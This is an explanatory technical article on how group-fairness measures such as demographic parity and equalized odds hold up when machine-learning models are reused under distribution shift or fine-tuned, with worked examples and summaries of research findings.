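# Keeping group fairness when a machine-learning model is reused in a new domain

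## Source models, target populations and group parity

Transfer learning reuses a machine-learning model outside the setting in which its developers trained it. The source domain is the population and task of the original training, and the target domain is the population and task of the reuse. Group fairness requires that a model treat demographic groups alike by a stated statistical measure. A sensitive attribute, such as recorded sex or race, defines those groups. Developers usually test group fairness on data from the source domain, and a good result may not hold for a new population or task. A source model can also introduce a bias that is absent from the target data.

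Such reuse is common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share them, and found large family trees of models derived from other models. Models further down a tree tended to have shorter documentation, with more templated and automatically generated text. Someone who reuses one of these later models may therefore know little about whose data trained the original.

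### How a source model gets reused

The simplest way to reuse a model is to deploy it unchanged on new inputs. *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (Schumann, Wang and colleagues, 2019) identifies cloud services as a common way this happens. A company offers one model through a programming interface, and customers apply it in settings the company never tested.

A second user may want only part of the model. A neural network first computes a vector of features, called a representation, from each input and then makes a prediction from that vector. The user can freeze the part that computes the representation and train a new classifier on its output. The new classifier can then use any information about sex or race that the representation contains.

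Fine-tuning continues training some or all of the source model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on target data. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The user of a large language model writes the new task into the input as an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples. The user can then influence gaps between groups only by changing that text or correcting the outputs.

The target can differ from the source in its population, its task or both. The population changes when, for example, a bank uses a model built to predict loan defaults in one region to predict them in another. The task changes when a hospital takes features that predict mortality and uses them to predict insurance claims for the same patients. The source error rates might still describe the target after a change of population, but not after a change of task, because nobody has yet measured a true positive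 rate for the new label. Schumann and colleagues add that the sensitive attribute may also change, as when a developer has balanced the model between men and women but the new user needs to balance it across racial groups.

### The parity criteria on one screening model

In this example, a model flags people for a follow-up test for a disease. Y is the true label, Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group, and a value of 1 for Y or Ŷ means positive. There are two groups of 1,000 people, and the model performs identically in both. Prevalence, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 0.30, so 300 people in each group have the disease. The true positive rate is 0.80, so the model flags 240 of them. The false positive rate is 0.10, so it also flags 70 of the 700 healthy people in each group.

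Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates, the acceptance rate being the share of a group that the model predicts positive:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

A group's acceptance rate is its prevalence times the true positive rate, plus the share of the group that is negative times the false positive rate. Here that is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.31 in both groups, so the demographic parity gap is zero.

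Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to this criterion. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched. And where prevalence differs between groups, it rules out even a perfect predictor. They proposed criteria that take the true label into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

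P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

Equalized odds requires this and also equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

The screening model satisfies equalized odds because both groups have a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10. When the rates differ between groups, the equalized odds gap is either the sum of the two differences or their average, which is half as large.

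The meanings of these names also vary between papers. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, and Schumann and colleagues define equal opportunity using false positive rates, so their figures can't be compared with those that use Hardt's definition.

Predictive parity concerns the people whom the model flags. It requires that a positive prediction be right equally often in each group:

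P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

This probability is the positive predictive value. In each group, the screening model flags 310 people, of whom 240 have the disease, so the value is 240 / 310 = 0.774.

The example satisfies every criterion at once because prevalence is equal in the two groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why that matters. With p for prevalence, PPV for positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, the quantities obey

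FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The screening figures fit: 0.30 / 0.70 × 0.226 / 0.774 × 0.80 = 0.10. If two groups have the same predictive value but different prevalence, their true and false positive rates cannot both match unless the model makes no false positives. Chouldechova applied this result to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at any cutoff where COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, its error rates had to differ by race. Similarly, if prevalence rises in only one group in the target population, the screening model will lose some of its parities.

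Worst-group accuracy is a different sort of measure, a floor. It takes the accuracy in each group-label cell (all examples that share both a group and a true label) and reports the lowest:

the minimum, over a and y, of P(Ŷ = y | A = a, Y = y)

The screening model is right for 870 of every 1,000 people, but its accuracy is 0.90 among healthy people and 0.80 among those with the disease, so its worst-group accuracy is 0.80. Worst-group accuracy can be far below the average. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a standard image network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They divided the images into cells by gender and hair colour; the smallest cell, blond men, held 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Average test accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy in the worst cell was 41.1%.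 The same model scored at least 99.9% in every cell on the training images, so testing it on those images would not have revealed the problem.

It makes sense to report both the performance for the worst-served group and the gap between groups, because a model can perform well for every group and still have a gap, or have no gap because it performs equally badly for everyone.

### Kinds of distribution shift

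A distribution shift is any change in how features, labels and groups are distributed. Which parities still hold after a shift depends heavily on which parts of the distribution changed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes, but the relationship between features and label within each group stays the same. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a population whose socioeconomic situation changes from year to year. A lender would receive more applications from people on low incomes, but the chance of default at any given income and other features would stay the same.

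Under group-conditional label shift, prevalence changes within groups, but the distribution of features in each group-label cell stays the same. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) describe a hospital that trains a disease model on data from 2019. By 2023, environmental factors have made the disease much more common in one demographic group, while its prevalence in the other has not changed. Within each group, the records of sick people still look the same as before.

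Demographic shift changes only the sizes of the groups, as when a clinic's patients go from half women to two-thirds women. If everything within each group is constant, a fixed model keeps its acceptance and error rates in each group, so the gaps between groups also stay the same. However, *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022) warns that fairness assurances often fail when some subgroups become more or less common. This can happen when the subgroups lie inside the groups being compared. For example, if the clinic's new women patients are mostly elderly, the model's rates for women as a whole can change.

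*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) uses the same idea to define a predictor as fair if its predictions remain stable when the composition of the protected groups changes. With two groups, if a share w of the population belongs to group 0, the overall acceptance rate is w times that group's rate plus (1 − w) times the other's. The slope of the overall rate in w is the difference between the two groups' rates, and its absolute value is the demographic parity gap. For the screening model the slope is zero, so the overall acceptance rate is 0.31 for any mixture of the two groups.

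In subpopulation shift, the same kinds of example occur in both domains but in different proportions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, includes 448,000 online comments that a model must label as toxic or not. Every demographic in the test comments also occurs in the training comments, but some are rare there, and the aim is good accuracy on each. Demographic shift and group-conditional label shift are both types of subpopulation shift, with groups as the subpopulations in the first and combinations of group and label in the second.

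Domain shift means that the target contains kinds of example that never occurred at the source. In another WILDS dataset, models learn to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and are tested on slides from a different hospital. Reweighting the old slides cannot show a model what the new hospital's slides look like. Koh and colleagues call this setting "domain generalization" and use "domain shift" for the whole family, so readers need to check how each paper uses the term. The same is true of covariate shift, which the survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) defines as any change in the features, without requiring their relationship to the label to stay fixed.

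Barrainkua and colleagues judge that most shifts in practice combine several kinds. The link between features and label can also change, which they call concept shift. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) used statistical independence tests to identify the structure of the shift in two medical applications, and found cases more complex than the literature often assumes. A hospital or bank therefore has to find out what kind of shift it faces before it can rely on a guarantee that holds under only one kind.

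### How the problem arose

Early researchers hoped to settle fairness once, at the source. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) imagined an impartial party that would convert records about people into a representation that removed group membership. Vendors could then build classifiers on it for their own purposes. The researchers tested a single change of task on one population. Using American census data, they learned a representation for predicting income, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and reused it to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower, and the demographic parity gap more than 97% smaller, than with a linear predictor using the raw inputs.

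Lan and Huan (2017), in *Discriminatory Transfer*, changed the population and got a discouraging answer. Their data described 1,994 American communities, and the task was to predict whether a community's crime rate was high. They compared communities with and without a large African American share of the population. In each of four settings they split the communities in two, for instance by median income, trained a linear model on one part and used it to help train a model on the other. The second model minimised its own squared prediction error plus a penalty

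λ × ‖w − w′‖²

where w′ stands for the source model's weights, w for the target model's, and λ for the strength of the pull towards the source. They measured fairness as the ratio of the two groups' true positive rates, with 1 as the ideal. (They call it an "equalized odds ratio", though it leaves out false positives and so measures equal opportunity.)

In the income setting, accuracy rose and fairness fell as λ increased to 0.01. The same pattern appeared in the other three settings and when both models were trained jointly.

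The source model in the main experiment was far from fair, with a ratio of 0.29, so part of the loss of fairness at the target may be inherited bias. Lan and Huan checked this by starting from a source model with a ratio of 0.98. Making that model fairer had lowered its accuracy on its own task from 0.80 to 0.61. As λ increased, fairness at the target still fell at first, but over the next range of values fairness and accuracy rose together. Lan and Huan conjectured that keeping the target model close to the source model may exclude some fair solutions, but they did not test this. The experiment used one dataset, linear models and fewer than 200 training communities per run, so it shows that transfer can reduce fairness but doesn't show how often.

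A year later Madras and colleagues reported that fairness could transfer. They trained a representation on the health records of more than 60,000 patients, against an adversary trained to predict each patient's age group from it. They then froze the representation and trained ordinary classifiers on it for ten new tasks, each predicting insurance claims for one medical condition. On seven of the ten tasks, their representation gave the smallest equalized odds gap of the five approaches they compared.

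Lan and Huan moved an ordinary model to a new population, whereas Madras and colleagues moved a representation built for fairness to new tasks on the same population. Their results therefore conflict less than they seem to, though Schumann and colleagues found it concerning that the two papers "show opposing effects". Schumann and colleagues also wrote that both papers had used the UCI Adult census data, but Lan and Huan used the crime data, and Madras and colleagues ran their transfer tests on the health records.

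### What a practitioner may hold

The choice of method depends first on what data is available from the target domain. Barrainkua and colleagues distinguish cases where the target data is labelled or unlabelled, each with or without group records, and the case where there is no target data. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists 26 methods, half of which need some access to target data.

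Access to the model's weights also matters, but some corrections work without it. Hardt and colleagues' method needs only scores, groups and true labels, so it can be applied to a model available only through an API. Asiaee and Aryan's method does not even need target labels, because it estimates each group's new prevalence from unlabelled data, assuming group-conditional label shift. Both methods set thresholds by group, so they require each person's group when a decision is made, which law or policy may forbid.

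| Target labels | Target group records | Access to weights | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning with a fairness penalty, or with some parameters specific to each group |
| Yes | Yes | No, scores only | New decision thresholds for each group |
| Few | Yes | Yes | Alignment of each group across domains, with the help of labelled source data |
| None | Yes | Yes | Retraining on reweighted source data, if the kind of shift is known |
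| None | Yes | No, scores only | Prevalence estimates from unlabelled data, then new thresholds, under group-conditional label shift |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fine-tuning that protects the worst-served examples, or that uses a proxy for the group |
| None | No | Yes | Training at the source for robustness to a range of possible shifts |

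## Work out whether parity will survive the move

Before retraining or correcting a model for a new population, a developer can often work out which parities the model would keep if left unchanged. When only prevalence has changed, simple algebra gives an exact answer. For some other shifts, there are upper bounds on the gap between groups, though these may be too loose to use. There is no bound for inputs unlike anything in the source data. The developer needs some evidence from the target domain to tell which case applies.

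### When only prevalence changes

Under group-conditional label shift, the features of sick people in each group keep the same distribution, and so do those of healthy people. A fixed model computes its scores from these features, so the score distributions don't change either. The true positive rate is the share of sick people who score above the model's threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy people who do, so both rates stay the same in each group. Equalized odds compares only these two rates, so the equalized odds gap at the target equals the gap at the source. Chen, Raab and colleagues noted this invariance in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022). Asiaee and Aryan gave a full proof in February 2026 and worked out what happens to the other criteria.

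Demographic parity behaves differently because it compares acceptance rates, and these depend on prevalence. Everyone whom the model accepts is either a true positive or a false positive, so, with p for the group's prevalence,

acceptance rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

The last form is a straight line in p, with slope TPR − FPR. For the screening model the slope is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so each extra percentage point of prevalence adds 0.7 points to the acceptance rate.

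Suppose prevalence in group 1 rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and nothing else changes. Of 1,000 people in that group, 500 now have the disease, and the model flags 400 of them. It also flags 50 of the 500 healthy people. The group's acceptance rate becomes 0.45, compared with 0.31 in group 0.

| Measure at the target | Group 0 (prevalence 0.30) | Group 1 (prevalence 0.50) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
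| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.774 | 0.889 | 0.115 |

A better model would drift further from parity. A perfect model has a slope of 1, so its acceptance rates would equal the prevalences and its demographic parity gap would be 0.20.

Asiaee and Aryan checked the formulas on synthetic data. They drew two groups of points from normal distributions, with source prevalences of 0.3 and 0.5, and varied the target prevalences from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.1. The equalized odds gap, measured as the sum of its two differences, stayed at about 0.03. The demographic parity gap ranged from near zero to more than 0.2 and closely followed the values they calculated from source error rates. Because they built the target data to satisfy the assumption, the experiment confirms the algebra but can't show how often real changes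 in prevalence take this form.

They also resampled American census records to set the prevalence of high income among women and men. An unadjusted model had a demographic parity gap of 0.216 when the prevalences were 0.08 and 0.45, and still had a gap of 0.149 when they were 0.20 and 0.25. A difference of 0.05 in prevalence can account for at most 0.05 of that second gap, so the rest must come from unequal error rates. Forecasting the gap therefore requires each group's true and false positive rates as well as its prevalence.

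Asiaee and Aryan argue that the assumption is most plausible when the change in prevalence comes from baseline risk or exposure. It would fail if prevalence rose because clinics tested more widely and found milder cases. The sick people would then differ from earlier cases, and the model would probably miss more of them.

### When demographic parity can survive

Asiaee and Aryan's impossibility theorem rules out demographic parity both before and after a change in prevalence, with two exceptions. The proof takes a few lines. Write D for TPR − FPR in each group, and suppose that the model satisfies parity at the source:

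FPR₀ + p₀ × D₀ = FPR₁ + p₁ × D₁

Suppose that it also does so at the target, where the prevalences are p₀′ and p₁′:

FPR₀ + p₀′ × D₀ = FPR₁ + p₁′ × D₁

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

(p₀′ − p₀) × D₀ = (p₁′ − p₁) × D₁

One exception is a classifier that carries no information, with D = 0 in both groups. It accepts sick and healthy people at the same rate, so prevalence makes no difference. The other is a pair of prevalence changes that happen to balance:

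(p₀′ − p₀) / (p₁′ − p₁) = D₁ / D₀

(The equation before the division also permits a mixed case, which the theorem leaves out. Parity survives if prevalence changes only in a group for which the classifier carries no information.)

In the screening example, D is 0.70 in both groups, so parity survives only if both prevalences change by the same number of percentage points. If both rise to 0.50, both acceptance rates rise to 0.45 and parity holds. If D were 0.35 in group 1, that group's prevalence would have to rise twice as much as the other group's.

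A remark elsewhere in the paper describes the balanced case as one where the ratio of new to old prevalence is the same in both groups. This doesn't match the theorem and can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 0.24 in one group, where prevalence is 0.20, and rates of 0.80 and 0.10 in the other, where prevalence is 0.40. Both acceptance rates are 0.38. If both prevalences rise by 50%, to 0.30 and 0.60, the acceptance rates become 0.45 and 0.52, and parity fails. If both rise by 0.10, to 0.30 and 0.50, both acceptance rates become 0.45 and parity holds, as the theorem requires.

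Predictive parity is fragile too, but the exception is different. Rearranging Chouldechova's identity gives

PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

The left side is the odds that a person the model flags has the disease. Label shift doesn't affect TPR / FPR, so predictive parity survives only if the odds of disease change by the same factor in both groups. In the example, the odds rise from 3:7 to 1:1 in group 1 but stay at 3:7 in group 0, which causes the 0.115 gap in the table.

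Some recent guarantees don't cover changes of this kind. Taturyan and colleagues require demographic parity to be stable when the mixture of groups changes, but they assume that the distribution of features and labels within each group stays the same. The screening model meets their criterion at the source, yet the rise in group 1's prevalence creates a gap of 0.14.

### Bounds for an uncertain shift

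A developer may know roughly how far prevalence could move but not in which direction. Chen and colleagues assumed a limit on the shift in each group and derived an upper bound on the gap for any target distribution within those limits. For label shift and two groups, their bound on the demographic parity gap is

target gap ≤ source gap + B₀ × |D₀| + B₁ × |D₁|

where B is the most that prevalence can change in a group. With more groups, the gap becomes the sum of the differences over all pairs, counting each pair once. The B × |D| terms then cover every group, and their sum is multiplied by the number of groups minus one.

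When only group 1's prevalence moves, from 0.30 to 0.50, the bound is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, which equals the true gap. If both prevalences rise to 0.50, the bound is 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.28, although the true gap is zero. The bound uses only the sizes of the changes, so it must cover the case where the prevalences move in opposite directions. If group 0's prevalence fell to 0.10 while group 1's rose to 0.50, the acceptance rates would be 0.17 and 0.45, and the gap would be 0.28. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of populations that respond to a model's decisions, the bound was likewise close to the simulated gap where the groups' acceptance rates moved apart, and overestimated it where they moved together. The acceptance-rate formula is a better choice for anyone who can estimate the new prevalences.

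For covariate shift, they gave every possible set of features a weight, which is its frequency in the group at the target divided by its frequency at the source. The weights average 1 over the source data, and their variance V measures how much the group's features have changed. With r for a group's acceptance rate at the source, the bound for two groups is

target gap ≤ source gap + √(r₀ × (1 − r₀) × V₀) + √(r₁ × (1 − r₁) × V₁)

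The proof starts from the fact that the change in a group's acceptance rate equals the covariance between the weights and the model's predictions, so the rate rises if the kinds of people the model tends to accept have become more common. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no prediction with acceptance rate r has a standard deviation of √(r × (1 − r)). The bound is therefore loosest for acceptance rates near one half.

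Suppose that half of each group is over 50 at the source and three-quarters at the target, with no change within either age band. People over 50 have a weight of 1.5 and everyone else has a weight of 0.5, so V = 0.25. The screening model's acceptance rate is 0.31 in both groups, so each group adds √(0.31 × 0.69 × 0.25) ≈ 0.23, and the bound is about 0.46.

Even in the worst case, this change in age produces a gap of 0.31, well below the bound of 0.46. This happens if everyone the model flags in one group is over 50 and everyone it flags in the other is younger. The first group's acceptance rate then rises to 0.31 × 1.5 = 0.465, and the second's falls to 0.31 × 0.5 = 0.155. A bound of 0.46 isn't useful to a hospital that wants to keep the gap below, say, 0.05.

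This derivation does not use true labels. A hospital with unlabelled target records that include each patient's group can therefore measure the demographic parity gap directly by running the model and counting acceptances in each group.

Equalized odds is harder to check because it needs labels, and covariate shift can change it. Suppose the screening model detects 95% of severe cases and 65% of mild ones, and the two are equally common, so the true positive rate is 0.80. If mild cases make up 80% of the sick people in one group in the target domain, that group's rate falls to 0.71, and an equal opportunity gap of 0.09 opens. Chen and colleagues bound this gap by finding the highest and lowest true positive rates each group could reach, then taking the largest possible difference between the groups.

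### Which shift occurred in American census data

Chen and colleagues tested which of their two assumptions fitted real changes better. They used about 1.6 million American Community Survey records from all fifty states between 2014 and 2018. The task was to predict from ten features, such as age, education and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. A conditional independence test gave each variable a divergence score, which was higher for variables more likely to have shifted.

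| Variable | Divergence score between states |
|---|---|
| Race | 0.255 |
| Sex | 0.0356 |
| Hours worked per week | 0.0356 |
| Class of worker | 0.0267 |
| Income label | 0.000129 |

Between states, the features shifted far more than the label. Within states over time, the label shifted more, with a score of 0.1 compared with less than 0.01 for every feature. The fixed $50,000 cutoff may explain part of the label's shift, since wages rose over the period.

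The researchers then trained simple threshold classifiers on one state or year and applied them to another. For the move from 2014 to 2018, the label-shift bound exceeded the real change in the demographic parity gap but had the same order of magnitude. For moves between states, the covariate-shift bound was useful only at some of the decision thresholds they tried.

This example shows that the same model can face different kinds of shift depending on whether it is reused in another place or at a later time. For an income model like this one, equalized odds is more likely to hold after a few years in the same state than after a move to another state. The example covers only one task in one country, so moves between places may not always change features, and moves over time may not always change labels. Both assumptions held only approximately, and Chen and colleagues warn that their bounds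 can't simply be added together when both kinds of shift occur at once.

### Inputs that the source never contained

The bounds above require the source data to include every kind of input found in the target, even if in different proportions. Under covariate shift, for example, if a kind of input never occurs in the source, its weight has a zero denominator and the bound is undefined.

*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is hard by treating each example as the result of several factors. These are the label, the sensitive attribute, and others that are irrelevant to the right answer, such as the equipment that produced an image. A subpopulation shift changes only how common each value of a factor is, while a domain shift gives at least one irrelevant factor a new value.

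Either shift can destroy parity if the model is fairer for some values of a factor than for others. For a factor F with two values, they write the equalized odds gap as a weighted average:

gap = P(F = 0) × (gap when F = 0) + P(F = 1) × (gap when F = 1)

Suppose a model has no gap on images from scanner A and a gap of 0.20 on images from scanner B. If 90% of the source images come from A, the gap there is 0.02. If 90% of the target images come from B, the gap rises to 0.18. A developer could have foreseen this by measuring the gap separately for each scanner. But if all the source images had come from A, the developer would have measured no gap and could not have predicted the gap on B from the source data.

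The formula assumes that the factor is independent of both group and label, and that the differences between groups run in the same direction for each value of the factor, since opposite differences would partly cancel. In hospitals, independence may well fail. Suppose a model is equally accurate for both groups on each scanner, with a true positive rate of 0.90 on scanner A and 0.60 on scanner B. If 80% of the sick patients in group 0 go through scanner A, but only 20% of those in group 1 do, the true positive rates are 0.84 and 0.66. The equal opportunity gap is then 0.18, even though it is zero on each scanner. A developer therefore needs to compare the model's error rates between scanners, as well as between groups on each scanner, and find out which patients go through which scanner.

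An and colleagues tested the difference between the two shifts with artificial images of solid objects, where they controlled every factor. The model had to recognise an object's shape, with colour as the sensitive attribute and size as the irrelevant factor. They trained a fair model on the source data using the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues. It stayed accurate and fair when they changed the proportions of large and small objects or reversed the correlation between colour and shape. It did poorly when the source contained only the two smallest of eight sizes and the target contained all eight.

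They found a similar failure when they trained models to classify gender in one collection of face photographs, with race as the sensitive attribute, and tested them on a collection from different sources.

| Model | Source accuracy | Source equalized odds gap | Target accuracy | Target equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.9% | 4.8 points | 74.5% | 9.9 points |
| Adversarial fairness training | 93.2% | 2.4 points | 74.4% | 9.8 points |

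Each gap here is the average of the two differences in error rates. Fairness training halved the gap on the source data but made almost no difference on the target data, so an audit of the source data alone would have favoured the fairness-trained model for a benefit that barely carried over. The paper's own remedy also trains on unlabelled target images.

### Diagnosis with a causal graph

Schrouff and colleagues use independence tests to identify the shift in real data. The tests require a causal graph and a small dataset from the target domain. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. For a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs, for example, arrows run from age and sex to the condition, and from all three to the photograph.

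The causal graph includes a node for the environment, which is 0 at the source and 1 at the target. An arrow from the environment to a variable means the variable's distribution, given its direct causes, differs between the two domains. An arrow to age means the populations have different age distributions. An arrow to the diagnosis means people of the same age and sex have different rates of disease, or doctors label the disease differently.

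The pattern of arrows determines which gaps are safe. From earlier work, Schrouff and colleagues take two conditions that each guarantee an unchanged gap for a fixed model:

- The demographic parity gap stays the same if the model's inputs have the same distribution in both domains within each group.
- The equalized odds gap stays the same if the inputs have the same distribution in both domains within each group-label cell.

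Group-conditional label shift satisfies the second condition. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a gap can also stay the same by coincidence, as in the balanced exception to the impossibility theorem.

To test for an arrow, they check whether a variable still differs between domains after balancing its causes. They train a classifier to tell source records from target records using only those causes, then use its output to weight the records so that the causes have matching distributions. They then test whether the weighted averages of the variable differ, repeating this on many resamples of the data. A photograph has too many dimensions to compare directly, so they replace it with the output of a model trained to predict the diagnosis. When they split one dataset at random, the test raised false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. When they removed some younger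 patients with a particular condition, it correctly detected the change in both age and diagnosis.

The first real case was a model that recognises 26 common skin conditions, plus a category for all others. Its developers trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two American states, and the target was 1,843 cases from Colombia. A prediction counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points at the source and 12.86 points in Colombia.

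The tests found arrows to all three kinds of variable, so neither condition for a stable gap held. The Colombian patients had a median age of 44, against 40 for the American patients. Three of the 27 categories differed in frequency even after age and sex were balanced. The images differed too. Among women over 65 with one type of benign growth, the median case had five photographs in the Colombian data and three in the American data.

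The second case was a model that predicts from the first 24 hours of intensive care whether a patient will stay more than three days. The source was 17,641 patients in a Boston hospital's general intensive care units, and the target was 10,442 patients in its cardiac units. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 to 2.7 percentage points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the model served patients aged 45 to 64 worse than other ages in the general units and better than other ages in the cardiac units. The size of the gap alone doesn't show such a reversal, so an audit should also record which group does worse.

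Here the tests showed differences in age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments. Once those causes were balanced, the tests showed no further difference in laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. The likely explanation is the reason for admission, which was missing from the model. It differs between general and cardiac units and affects nearly everything else.

Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the intensive care model's predictions at the source to equalize error rates across age groups. This cut the source equalized odds gap almost to zero and the source accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, where several shifts occurred at once, the same correction raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. A correction for demographic parity also worked at the source but slightly increased the gap at the target.

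A test on a small sample may miss a real difference, so Schrouff and colleagues advise using the method to find problems, not to certify that a variable is stable. The test compares averages, so it can also miss changes that leave the average unchanged. The graph is an assumption, and nobody can test a variable that one domain didn't record. The tests on diagnoses also need target labels.

### A diagnostic procedure

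These results suggest an order of work for a developer who holds a source model and some target data.

1. Record each group's prevalence, true positive rate and false positive rate at the source, and note which group does worse. Repeat this for any factor that may change, such as scanner, clinic or age band.
2. Ask people who know the target what it contains that the source did not. New equipment, new categories in a form or a new way of assigning labels all count. If there is anything of this kind, source error rates can't be trusted for the affected cases.
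3. Run the unchanged model on target inputs. If they come with group records, the acceptance rates give the demographic parity gap without any labels.
4. Check for group-conditional label shift. If it holds, a group's new prevalence is (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), with the error rates from the source. The answer should be the same at every threshold, apart from sampling error.
5. If some target labels are available, draw the causal graph and test each variable for an arrow from the environment.

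The check in step 4 can expose a false assumption before any target labels arrive. In the example, an acceptance rate of 0.45 in group 1 implies a prevalence of (0.45 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.50. Suppose that at a stricter threshold the source TPR is 0.60 and the FPR is 0.04. A prevalence of 0.50 then predicts an acceptance rate of 0.32. If the actual rate at that threshold is only 0.25, the implied prevalence is 0.375, and something besides prevalence must have changed. Agreement between thresholds is weaker evidence that only prevalence changed, because other changes could produce the same scores. The estimate is also unreliable when TPR − FPR is small, since dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the rates.

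The findings then determine which gaps a developer can forecast and which ones need measuring.

| What has changed | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes only | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Prevalence within groups only | Forecast from FPR + p × (TPR − FPR) | Unchanged |
| The mix of features, with their link to the label fixed | Measure on unlabelled target data | Estimate from reweighted source data |
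| New kinds of input | Measure on unlabelled target data | Measure on labelled target data |
| Several of these, or unclear | Measure on unlabelled target data | Measure on labelled target data |

If demographic parity is the requirement and only prevalence has changed, new thresholds for each group may be enough. For the cases in the last two rows, a fairness correction tuned on source data could make matters worse, as it did in the cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues suggest first running such a model in an observational trial, where its predictions don't affect care. The hospital can then collect outcomes for each group and decide whether to retrain the model before using it in care.

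## Test the source model for bias that outlasts fine-tuning

The forecasts in the previous section assume that the model's weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so error rates in the source domain no longer determine the gaps between groups in the target domain. Some of the source model's group bias may still persist, which researchers call bias transfer. A developer can test for it before choosing a source model.

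### Compare source models on the same target data

A gap between groups in a fine-tuned model's results can come from the source model or from the target data, and measuring that one model can't separate the two. The test is to fine-tune several differently biased source models on the same target data and compare the resulting gaps. Training another model from scratch on the target data shows how large a gap that data produces without a source model.

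Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a source model that it suspects of bias, and the resulting model's false positive rates differ by 0.12 between two groups. A less biased source model, fine-tuned on the same records, has a gap of 0.05, and so does a model trained from scratch. About 0.07 of the first model's gap therefore came from its source model. If all three models had a gap of 0.12, the cause would probably be the hospital's own records, and changing the source model would not help.

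Two ready-made source models usually differ in more than bias, so researchers often build a pair that differ only in their training data. With little target data, the model trained from scratch may be much less accurate than the fine-tuned ones, so a small gap between groups may only mean that it performs badly for every group.

### Biases that survived unbiased target data

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start with a linear model to show why a bias might persist. For one training example with features x and label y, the gradient of the loss is

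(σ(w · x) − y) × x

where w stands for the weights and σ turns the score into a probability. Every training step therefore moves the weights along the features of some target example. If a feature is zero in all the target data, its weight never moves. A source model that relied heavily on that feature will rely on it just as heavily after fine-tuning.

They then planted a bias in image networks by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and training source models on the result. After fine-tuning the models on target images without squares, they pasted the square onto test images and counted how often a correct prediction became wrong. Models from the altered source made more of these errors than models from a clean source. The effect was stronger when they retrained only the last layer than when they retrained the whole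 network. When they retrained the whole network, most of the other network designs they tried were less affected than their main one.

Next they put squares on target images at random, so that the squares predicted nothing. This removed the bias when all layers could change, but only part of it when the earlier layers were frozen.

An experiment on CelebA by Salman and colleagues is more relevant to group fairness. They trained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using 10,000 images in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. They then fine-tuned it on another 10,000 images with equal numbers of old men, young men, old women and young women. Even when they retrained every layer, the fine-tuned model was more sensitive to gender than one whose source data had been balanced.

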